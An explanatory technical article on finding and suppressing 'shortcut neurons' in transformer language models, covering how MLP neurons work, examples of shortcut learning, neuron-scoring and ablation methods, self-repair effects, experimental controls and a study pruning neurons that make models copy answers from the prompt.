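# Suppressing shortcut neurons in language models

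## Neurons, shortcuts and what suppression can change

A shortcut neuron is a small computing unit inside a language model whose activity pushes the model towards an answer through a cue, a copied label or a memorised solution, without the steps the task calls for. Researchers look for these neurons, suppress them by deleting them, scaling them down or replacing their values, and measure the effect on the model's answers. This intervention is part of the definition because a neuron that is active whenever the model goes wrong might not be causing the errors.

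Researchers suppress shortcut neurons in the hope that a model often has two ways to reach an answer, a shortcut and a sound method, and will use the sound method once the shortcut is removed. But removing the shortcut might also leave the model with no way to reach the answer. To tell these outcomes apart, we first need to understand what a neuron does.

### The neuron inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, also known as the feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, so the vector at any depth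 is a running sum. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it for layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a$ is the attention output, $m$ is the MLP output and $r^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into logits, a score for every token in the vocabulary; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. On a multiple-choice question the answer comes down to the logits of "A", "B", "C" and "D".

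The neurons sit in the MLP. In most recent open models the MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \text{down}\big(\text{act}(\text{gate}(x)) \times \text{up}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token position, after a rescaling step. The matrices *gate* and *up* each produce one number per neuron from $x$. The function *act* is usually Swish, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to nearly zero. The multiplication goes neuron by neuron, and its result is the neuron's activation. Finally *down* scales each neuron's fixed output vector by that activation and adds up all the scaled vectors. For a single neuron $j$, with gate weights $g_j$, up weights $u_j$ and output vector $d_j$, the activation and the neuron's contribution to the residual stream are

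$$h_j = \text{act}(g_j \cdot x) \times (u_j \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = h_j\, d_j$$

Suppose the gate value is 3 and the up value is 2. The activation is then about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 copies of its output vector. If the up value is −2 instead, the neuron subtracts 5.7 copies. If the gate value is −3, the activation is close to zero for any modest up value. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, draw attention to this change of sign. The sign change matters for suppression because one neuron can push towards an answer on some inputs and away from it on others, and deleting the neuron removes both effects. Older models lack the gate. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, give the older formula, $\sigma(W_1x+b_1)W_2+b_2$,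 which has a single set of input weights. When $\sigma$ is ReLU, a common choice that turns negative numbers into zero, the neuron can only add its output vector, not subtract it.

A neuron affects the logits directly, through the final matrix, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Its output vector alone is therefore not enough to determine the neuron's function.

An older worry is that single neurons are the wrong thing to study, because a model may spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts. The evidence from Arora and colleagues is fairly encouraging. They looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, choose "are" over "is" after a plural subject. When they held all but about 200 neurons at their average activation, the model kept its preference almost completely. On questions that lead from a city to its state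 and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as the step from city to state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons. These tasks are templated, and messier ones may need many more neurons. Still, steps of reasoning can depend on sets of neurons small enough to switch off. That is useful, but careless suppression could remove a reasoning step along with the shortcut.

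### One question, several routes to an answer

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

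*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) defines shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may not hold at test time. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on familiar data but fails when a cue, a format or a memorised item is missing or misleading. "It is near, so walk" is a shortcut because it usually gives the right answer for trips to a coffee shop but the wrong one for the car wash, where the car has to be there too.

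A heuristic is a simple partial rule that favours some answers, and it need not be a shortcut. For example, "prefer walking for short trips" gives the wrong answer if it is the only rule used by someone who wants to wash their car at a nearby car wash. The same heuristic is useful when combined with a check on whether the car must come along, since someone who only wants to buy a gift card there should walk. Much of the literature doesn't clearly distinguish the two terms, and Ali and colleagues describe shortcuts in terms of shallow heuristics. The distinction matters because language models use heuristics to do arithmetic.

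The question went viral, so a model with enough 2026 text in its training data could also output "drive" simply because it had memorised the answer. Nobody could distinguish this from understanding using the original question.

Genuine reasoning, in a testable sense, means reaching the answer through the steps the task requires, so that the model still succeeds when the shortcut is absent or misleading. The car wash test uses two questions, and the correct answer is "drive" for the wash and "walk" for the gift card. A model that relies on the shortcut gets the first question wrong, and one that has memorised "drive" gets the second wrong.

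Li and colleagues built 100 pairs on this pattern, each with a small edit that reverses the action human raters prefer (carrying a couch becomes carrying a lamp), and ran ten models on them. Claude Opus 4.6 took the hidden requirement into account in essentially every trial where it applied. It also acted as if the requirement applied in 18% of the trials where it did not, compared with about 10% for the human raters and 39% for Llama 4 Scout. A test made only of car-wash questions would not have revealed these errors, since a model that always picks the cautious option gets full marks.

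Li and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred "drive" on all six phrasings of the car-wash question, but its correct answer depended rather little on the car. When they varied the distance, its preference followed the same kind of curve as those of the six models that failed. It leaned only weakly towards walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce "drive". The researchers rightly claim nothing about internal computation, because paired questions can show whether an answer depends on the right fact, but finding out how requires studying the neurons.

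### Where models pick up shortcuts

Researchers had long known that models learn shortcuts during training. In 2023, *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, by Tang, Kong and colleagues, showed that models can also pick them up from a few examples in the prompt. The team gave models four labelled examples of a task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and added a trigger to the examples with one particular label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test reviews with a different correct label. With the sentence as the trigger, the accuracy of Meta's OPT-13B model fell from 96.0% to 62.3%. When the trigger appeared only in the examples, accuracy changed by only a few points, so the trigger had not simply made the prompt harder to read.

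Tang and colleagues also reported that larger models' scores fell further, but their results don't show this consistently. On product reviews with the sentence trigger, the largest OPT model's score fell the least of the four. GPT2-base, the smallest model in the study, had little room to fall because it scored about 50% to begin with. The models are also old now. The lasting contribution is the design of the test, in which the cue suggests the opposite of the correct answer.

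A recent example of shortcuts learned in training involves theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on ExploreToM, a set of short stories with questions about where things are and who believes what. One of their three methods trained the model to predict the correct answer label without showing any reasoning, and the other two used reinforcement learning. The smaller model's accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 49.5% to over 93% with every method. On Hi-ToM, a harder set that includes questions of the form "where does A think B thinks C thinks the beans are?", its accuracy fell from 38.5% to under 33%. The larger model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to at least 94.3% on ExploreToM and fell from 43.6% to about 35% or less on Hi-ToM.

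The reason seems to be that two simple rules can answer most questions about the stories. If a question asks about a room, naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time, and this rule applies to 58% of the data. For the remaining questions, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together the two rules reach 87% accuracy without using any information about what the characters believe.

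The fall on Hi-ToM is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own. Zhong and colleagues found that one simple rule, about where the object was when a certain character left the scene, gets 95% of the benchmark right. A high score on Hi-ToM therefore would not prove that a model reasons about beliefs. The drop shows that what the models learned on ExploreToM did not transfer, but it cannot show how much reasoning about beliefs they had before training or lost during it.

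### Why the mix of cues decides the score

Suppose that someone finds the neurons behind a shortcut and suppresses them. Does accuracy go up or down? An invented example shows that the question has no answer yet. A model scores 90% on questions where a cue points to the right answer and 40% on questions where the cue misleads. After suppression it scores 66% and 64%. The cue has almost stopped mattering, which was the purpose. The overall score depends on how many questions of each sort the test contains:

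| Share of questions with a helpful cue | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.0% | 65.8% | −19.2 points |
| 50% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 45.0% | 64.2% | +19.2 points |

Suppressing the neurons lowers accuracy by 24 points on questions with helpful cues and raises it by 24 points on the rest. If a share $h$ of the questions have helpful cues, overall accuracy changes by $24(1-2h)$ points, which can be anything from a 24-point loss to a 24-point gain. A change in overall accuracy therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the test's mix of cues. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of question is more informative, and here it shrinks from 50 points to 2.

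This also happens in real tests. Matton and colleagues had models judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct, with a user's opinion added at the end ("I think this solution is incorrect"). They fine-tuned six models on data in which 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones carried that opinion. They then tested the models on three versions of the same 2,600 solutions, with the opinions matched to the truth as in training, balanced, or reversed. On the reversed version the models scored an AUROC of 0.06, which means they had a 6% chance of ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one. Random guessing would give 50%. Without fine-tuning the models scored 0.11, so they already relied on the user's opinion.

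The remedy was to run each solution with every possible opinion attached and average the predictions, without altering any neurons. This brought the fine-tuned models to about 0.7, so they did have some information about whether the solutions were correct, but the opinion had masked it. Anyone who suppresses shortcut neurons assumes a similar situation, in which the model has useful information that the shortcut masks.

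An overall score can also rise while performance falls on the questions an intervention targets. Li and colleagues tried a prompt that tells the model to list the necessary conditions before it answers. On a broader set of 500 questions, the share that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the questions where the hidden requirement applies, which the prompt was meant to improve, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The gain came from questions where the requirement had been edited out and the obvious answer was correct.

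Researchers also suppress neurons for different reasons. Some prune neurons to raise accuracy on a task, so a drop in accuracy is a failure. Others want to remove the inflated score of a model that was trained on the test questions. They intend accuracy on those questions to drop, as long as it doesn't also drop on new ones. Still others switch neurons off to explain a computation such as addition, and the size of the drop measures how much those neurons contributed to it.

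## How to find shortcut neurons and turn them down

Studies of shortcut neurons mostly follow the same procedure. Researchers build inputs on which the shortcut and the sound method give different answers, and score each neuron by how much it favours the shortcut answer. They choose how many of the top-scoring neurons to suppress, and in which layer, using data separate from the final test data. Then they suppress those neurons and, in a separate run, the same number of random neurons, to check whether the choice of neurons mattered.

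### Inputs that separate the two answers

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) look for neurons that make a model copy an answer from the examples in its prompt. One of their prompts pairs "Dolphin" with 2 and "Beautiful" with 5, and the model has to give the number for "Octopus". The rule is to count vowels, so the correct answer is 3, and a model that answers 2 or 5 has probably copied. In their prompts, the correct answer never matches a label in the examples. If the last word were "Table", a model could get 2 by counting or by copying, and no score computed on that prompt would show which it had done.

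Even a well-built prompt leaves some doubt, because a model can miscount and give one of the labels by accident. If it picked a wrong number from 1 to 8 at random, it would match one of the two labels two times in seven.

A convenient quantity to track on such prompts is the margin

$$F = \text{logit(shortcut answer)} - \text{logit(correct answer)}$$

A shortcut neuron raises $F$. A neuron that raises the logits of all numbers equally does not favour copying, so it leaves $F$ unchanged.

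Leaked test questions need a different contrast, because the memorised answer is also the correct one. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tune one copy of a base model on test questions and another on other data, then compare the two on the same questions.

### Scoring the neurons

The cheapest score is the difference in a neuron's activation between two models, or between prompts with and without the cue. From here on, $a_j$ stands for the activation of neuron $j$. For a set $D$ of questions, Zhu and colleagues compute

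$$S_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(a_j^{\text{con}}(x) - a_j^{\text{un}}(x)\big)^2}$$

where "con" marks the contaminated model, "un" marks the uncontaminated one, and both activations come from the last token of the prompt. One run of each model per question gives the scores of all neurons at once. The main expense is training the two models.

A neuron's activation can differ greatly between the models and still have little effect on the margin. If neuron A's activation differs by 4 and each unit moves the margin by 0.01, the neuron accounts for 0.04 of the margin. If neuron B's activation differs by only 0.5 but each unit moves the margin by 1, it accounts for 0.5. Neuron A's score is still eight times as high. Squaring also discards the direction of the difference, so a neuron that weakens the shortcut can score as high as one that strengthens it. Zhu and colleagues therefore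 combine this score with a causal test.

Gradients can be used to estimate each neuron's effect on the output. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron. But it only describes small changes around the current activation, so it can miss the effect of switching a neuron off. For example, take a toy model with a single neuron, whose output is $f(a) = \min(1, 2a)$ at activation $a$. The output rises until $a$ reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. At $a = 1$ the gradient is therefore 0, although switching the neuron off by setting $a$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

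Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed a remedy, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They add up the gradients on a straight path from a baseline to the actual value. They wrote the method for a network's inputs, but it carries over to neurons. With a baseline of zero, the score of neuron $j$ is

$$\text{IG}_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

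In the toy model, the gradient is 2 while $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Ablation, or removing a component to see what changes, gives the same score, $f(1) - f(0) = 1$. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over a few steps. With the 20 steps that Ali and colleagues use for copying, the toy score is 0.9 or 1, depending on which gradient the software uses at the corner, $\alpha = 0.5$.

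Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that when all neurons rise from zero together, their scores add up to the whole change in the output, $F(a) - F(0)$. If one neuron rises alone while the others keep their values, then by the fundamental theorem of calculus its score is the output with that neuron minus the output without it. The formulas in the copying study and in the multiple-choice study by Ali and colleagues also change one neuron at a time, but they scale its weight instead of its activation. Read literally, computing them takes many gradient calculations to get a number that a single ablation would provide.

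Raising all the neurons' activations together takes far less computation than ablating the neurons one at a time. Llama-7B, an older model from Meta, has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or about 352,000 in all. Ablating each neuron separately on 300 prompts takes more than 100 million runs, while raising all the activations in 20 steps takes 6,000 gradient calculations.

A neuron's score also depends on which output is being explained. In the multiple-choice study, Ali and colleagues use the highest logit, whichever answer it belongs to, so they need no labels to score neurons. But a neuron that supports a correct answer can then score as high as one that supports a shortcut, and only the later search over layers and amounts can distinguish them.

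The copying study uses the gap in probability between a copied label and the correct answer, which is closer to the question. However, Ali and colleagues take the absolute value of the gap, so a neuron also gains a positive score when it widens the correct answer's lead over a label. Before averaging, they rescale each neuron's scores so that its lowest score across the prompts becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. As printed, this step discards the size of the effect. A neuron with scores of 0.01, 0.01 and 0 on three prompts averages 0.67 after rescaling, while one with scores of 3, 1 and 1 averages 0.33.

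Activation patching measures an effect by actually making the change. Researchers record activations in a reference run, on another input or in another model, and then run the model again with those activations in place of its own for a set $N$ of neurons. The causal effect on the margin is

$$\Delta_N = F(x) - F(x \mid a_N \leftarrow a_N^{\text{ref}})$$

Zhu and colleagues need an effect on whole worked solutions, so they patch at every token. The base model reads the text so far, they copy its activations for the chosen neurons into the model under test, that model adds one token, and the cycle repeats. With $A$ for accuracy on the contaminated benchmark, their score for a set of neurons is

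$$C_N = \big(A_{\text{con}} - A_{\text{con}}^{\text{patch}}\big) + 1 - \big(A_{\text{un}} - A_{\text{un}}^{\text{patch}}\big)$$

If patching lowers the contaminated model's accuracy from 80% to 45% and the uncontaminated model's from 40% to 38%, the score is $0.35 + 1 - 0.02 = 1.33$. A set of neurons scores 1 if patching it has no effect or lowers both models' accuracy by the same amount.

This formula sets no target accuracy for the contaminated model. Lowering that model's accuracy to 20%, which may be below its real ability, would raise the score to 1.58. The term for the uncontaminated model offers some protection, but the two models might rely on different neurons to solve problems without shortcuts.

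Patching is also slow because each set of neurons needs a new round of generation with two models running. Zhu and colleagues therefore score neurons in groups of 512, which makes 688 groups in Llama 2 7B. These scores don't show which neurons within a group matter.

### When another neuron does the same job

Scoring neurons one at a time fails when two neurons do the same job. Let $f = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, so the output is 1. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Integrated gradients give the first neuron a score of 0 if only $a_1$ rises from 0 to 1, because the second neuron keeps the output at 1 throughout. If both activations rise together, with $a_1 = a_2 = \alpha$, the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each neuron is then 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each scores 0.5.

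This can mislead a study of shortcuts in two ways. If $f$ is the strength of a shortcut, suppressing one neuron has no effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the neuron is not involved. If $f$ is a necessary step of reasoning, each neuron looks safe to prune, but pruning both destroys the step.

Raising neurons together doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a model with $f = 0.5a_1 + 0.5a_2$, each neuron also scores 0.5, but removing either one halves the output. To tell which case applies, one has to remove the neurons one at a time and then together.

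A backup neuron can also stay inactive until the main neuron is removed. Suppose the backup is in a later layer and has activation $a_2 = \max(0, 1 - a_1)$, and the output is $f = a_1 + a_2$. Normally $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$. Removing the main neuron raises $a_2$ to 1, so the output doesn't change. Integrated gradients give the backup a score of 0 even on a joint path, because its actual activation is 0.

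Real language models behave somewhat like this. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, through a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is the change in that logit when all later layers keep their original outputs, and the total effect is the change when later layers can respond. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop, so a replacement that directly lowered the logit by 1 lowered it by about 0.3 in total.

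Part of the response came from a later attention layer, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally push the preferred answer down and now pushed less. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The model was trained without dropout, which had been proposed as an explanation because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy.

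In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) worked at a finer scale, removing single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, from several families of models running on ordinary text. Later components often made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

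Some of this "repair" is only arithmetic. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S'$ is the size after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5 of it, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The change is $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so rescaling by 2% has hidden about two fifths of the loss. They estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough one.

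Individual neurons can also compensate for a removed attention head. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, all on tokens where the head mattered most. Often, this neuron had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less once the head was removed. Different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. It may therefore be impossible to compile a fixed list of backup neurons.

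For attention heads, at least, there is now a practical way to find backups. In GPT-2 small, three heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Their method scores a candidate $u$ by

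$$\text{comp}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, main set already gone}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, main set intact})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the resulting change in the output. The silent backup in the toy model would score $1 - 0 = 1$. In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model.

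The method needs two runs for each candidate and input, twice as many as plain ablation, and a main set to start from. A gradient approximation did almost as well on the same task, which matters for neurons because there are so many of them. Someone who has found a set of shortcut neurons could suppress it, rescore the remaining neurons, and see which have become more important. Gong and colleagues tested only heads, so it is unclear how well the method works for neurons.

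Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on to repair the loss. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. One or two neurons per model carried over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers then varied the signal in those neurons and measured what later components contributed. They write $\lambda$ for the signal's strength, with $\lambda = 1$ in the normal run, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is the one for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line,

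$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope. They call these 52 "counterweights" because each opposes the signal in proportion to its strength.

The silent neuron in the toy model fits this description too, since $1 - a_1$ is a straight line. Their result is evidence against a different kind of backup, one that starts only when the signal has fallen below some level. The evidence is good for true/false verdicts at a single token, but the proportions may not hold elsewhere, because they chose components whose output vectors clearly favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

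Components also oppose each other in models that nobody has interfered with. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution weakened the opposition, and in some early layers the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing contribution. So halving a neuron's activation may not halve its effect on the answer, even if no other neuron does the same job.

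### Zero, mean, scaled or patched

Suppression replaces $a_j$ with something else, and each choice rests on an assumption.

| Form | New activation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $0$ | Zero means that the signal is absent |
| Mean replacement | $\bar a_j$, an average over inputs | The average carries no cue |
| Scaling | $s\,a_j$ with $0 < s < 1$ | A weaker activation has a weaker effect |
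| Patching | $a_j^{\text{ref}}(x)$ | The reference run lacks the shortcut and is otherwise comparable |

Pruning turns a neuron off permanently by setting some of its weights to zero. In a gated neuron, zeroing the gate weights is enough, because Swish(0) = 0 makes the activation zero. In the older design with a bias, zeroing only the input weights leaves a constant activation of $\sigma(b)$, so pruning must also zero the output weights or the bias.

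The assumption behind zeroing can fail badly. Imagine a neuron with an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Its signal is the difference between the two, and the neutral value is 4. Ahmad and colleagues convert any replacement value $v$ into a strength,

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the pair and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. For the true statement, $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -2$, so zeroing gives $\lambda = -4$. This doesn't remove the signal for "true" but replaces it with a signal for "false" four times the usual strength. For the false statement the result is $+4$, the same push towards "false". If the two activations were 4.1 and 3.9, the strength would be 40. Pruning such a neuron could change many answers without showing that the neuron was harmful.

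Zero is an ordinary value for a gated neuron whose gate is often closed, but zeroing a tenth of a layer at once may also silence neurons that are always active or that normally fire together. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can produce internal states that no input would cause and that the model was never trained to handle. They removed one head in Pythia-160M in three ways and checked how often the final division then amplified the remaining logits. This happened on every token they examined when they zeroed the head's output, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its mean, and on 90.66% when they substituted the head's output on unrelated text. They recommend either freezing the size $S$ at its original value or avoiding zeroing.

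Mean replacement keeps a neuron near its usual level, but its effect depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 when the cue is present and 3 when it is absent. The average is 4 if half the inputs contain the cue, but 4.8 if nine in ten do. Setting the neuron to 4.8 would make it act on every input almost as if the cue were present, instead of suppressing the shortcut.

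Scaling is gentler and adjustable, but a single setting can hide a neuron's effect. In the first toy model, with $f(a) = \min(1, 2a)$ and $a = 1$, halving the activation leaves the output at 1, while cutting it to a quarter lowers the output to 0.5. Anyone who tried only $s = 0.5$ would conclude that the neuron had no effect.

Patching from a reference model can give the neuron a different value on each input. It makes sense only if neuron $j$ has roughly the same function in both models, which is plausible when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Patching in the base model's activations can also remove useful skills that fine-tuning added to those neurons, along with the shortcut. The reference model has to run alongside the patched one, so the method suits testing a model better than everyday use.

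### Choosing the layer, the number and the strength

Scores rank neurons but don't determine how many to suppress, so researchers usually choose the number by trial. In the copying study, Ali and colleagues try pruning 1% to 10% of the neurons throughout the network, in steps of 1%. They compute scores on 300 vowel-counting prompts and compare the settings on another 100.

The separate set is necessary because the setting that scores best out of many owes part of its score to luck. In a model with 32 layers, testing ten amounts per layer gives 320 settings. On 100 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If all the settings were equally good and their results independent, the best-scoring one would still beat the average by about 14 points. The true inflation is smaller because the results are not independent, since all settings share the same prompts and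 most of the same network. But it is still large enough to make the best setting's accuracy on those 100 prompts an unreliable estimate of the benefit. Ali and colleagues use other tasks to estimate the benefit.

In the multiple-choice study, Ali and colleagues use the same ten examples to score neurons and to choose which layer to prune and by how much. The reported accuracies come from separate test sets, so this doesn't inflate them, but it makes the choice unreliable. Pruning 5% to 40% in steps of 5%, in each of 32 layers, gives 256 settings. Ten examples allow only 11 different accuracies, so many settings must tie, and something other than accuracy then decides between them.

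The content of the selection data matters as much as its size. In the vowel-counting prompts, the correct answer never appears among the labels, so a setting that made the model avoid every number in its prompt would score very well on them but fail whenever a label was correct. The selection data should therefore mix prompts with helpful cues and prompts with misleading ones, so that researchers can look for a setting that narrows the accuracy gap between the two. It should also include some ordinary text to detect general damage to the model.

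When researchers scale neurons, they can plot the margin against $s$. If the margin falls steadily as $s$ goes from 1 to 0, that supports the choice of neurons, while a jump at a single value may well be luck. All of these choices have to be final before anyone looks at the test results.

### The random-neuron control

Removing neurons can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. For example, a model that answers "A" too often might improve after almost any disturbance that makes it choose "A" less often. The random-neuron control checks for this by applying the same suppression to the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer. In the multiple-choice study, random pruning generally failed to improve on the original model, which suggests that the scores identified neurons with a specific effect.

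Researchers need to compare the targeted neurons with more than one random set, because results vary between random sets. With 19 random sets, a targeted set that was no better than random would rank first only one time in 20. If researchers report the best of 256 targeted settings, they should also run the same search over layers and amounts of suppression for each random set and report its best result. Otherwise the targeted set may do better only because they tried more settings for it.

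A random set can also be too weak a control. Many neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt, so suppressing 500 at random may hardly disturb the model, while the top 500 by integrated gradients are influential almost by definition. A fairer control uses neurons whose suppression disturbs the model equally. Gong and colleagues did this for attention heads by drawing 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. When these sets replaced the real one, their method ranked a known backup head above another head only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The same matching would work for neurons and would show whether a gain in accuracy comes from suppressing a shortcut or from suppressing any group of influential neurons.

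## Pruning neurons that copy answers from the prompt

Language models can often work out a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. This is called in-context learning. Sometimes a model repeats one of the example answers instead of working out the task. Ali and colleagues define a copying error as a wrong answer that appears among the example answers, so a copied answer that happens to be right doesn't count as an error.

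Ali and colleagues first posted their study in October 2024 and published it in March 2026. They hypothesized that a small group of neurons causes copying on many different tasks. If so, researchers could use one artificial task to find these neurons, then prune them to improve results on other tasks.

### Finding the neurons by counting vowels

The artificial task is the vowel counting described earlier. Ali and colleagues built 400 two-example prompts from dictionary words with one to eight vowels, 300 for scoring neurons and 100 for validation. In the scoring they concentrated on prompts where the model had copied. For each prompt, the score of neuron $j$ is

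$$\text{IG}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{2} w_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \big|P(y_i \mid \alpha w_j) - P(\hat y \mid \alpha w_j)\big|}{\partial w_j}\, d\alpha$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the example answers, $\hat y$ is the correct answer and $w_j$ stands for the neuron's input weights. This applies integrated gradients to the weights, in 20 steps. A neuron scores highly if it widens the gap in probability between an example answer and the correct one.

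Ali and colleagues then used the validation prompts to choose one layer and the share of its neurons to prune, from 1% to 10%. For GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the best choice was 5% of the first layer, or about 150 of its 3,072 neurons. The first layer was also the best choice for four of the other nine models in the main comparison. This is a little surprising, because a model has hardly begun to combine the information in its prompt at that depth. These neurons probably affect copying indirectly, through later layers.

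As printed, the pruning formula sets only weights to zero, which isn't enough for neurons with a bias, such as those in GPT-2.

### Accuracy on 18 other tasks

The main test has seven algorithmic tasks (such as giving the next letter), five linguistic ones (such as turning singular nouns into plurals) and six that need knowledge (such as naming a country's capital). The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, calculated from the accuracies that Ali and colleagues report. Bloom comes from BigScience, an open research project. The Mamba figures appear only in the 2024 version by Ali and colleagues. Mamba is not a transformer, so its pruned units are only roughly comparable to neurons.

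| Model | One example: before | After | Four examples: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 27.1% | 35.1% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 39.8% | 46.2% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| Bloom-560M | 36.2% | 42.3% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| Bloom-1.1B | 42.9% | 46.8% | 66.9% | 69.5% |
| OPT-125M | 14.8% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| OPT-350M | 24.9% | 29.3% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| OPT-1.3B | 36.1% | 41.4% | 64.1% | 67.8% |
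| OPT-2.7B | 39.2% | 44.1% | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| Mamba-130M | 31.4% | 41.0% | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| Mamba-370M | 49.7% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 72.1% |

Every model improved on average, with larger gains when the prompt had only one example. Some gains on single tasks were large. With two examples, OPT-1.3B's accuracy at converting letters to lower case rose from 24% to 83%, and GPT-2 Small's accuracy at giving the next letter rose from 17% to 55%. The largest loss was 4 points, in GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at naming the last item in a list.

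The gains depend heavily on the type of task. With four examples, GPT-2 Small gained an average of 10.8 points on the linguistic tasks but only 1.3 on the knowledge tasks, and its accuracy on capitals did not change. This fits the hypothesis, because pruning can stop a model from repeating "Paris" but can't teach it a capital it doesn't know.

Fine-tuning on vowel counting did not help as much as pruning. On the linguistic tasks with four examples, Bloom-560M scored 50% both before and after fine-tuning, compared with 59% after pruning. So training on the vowel data alone doesn't explain the gains.

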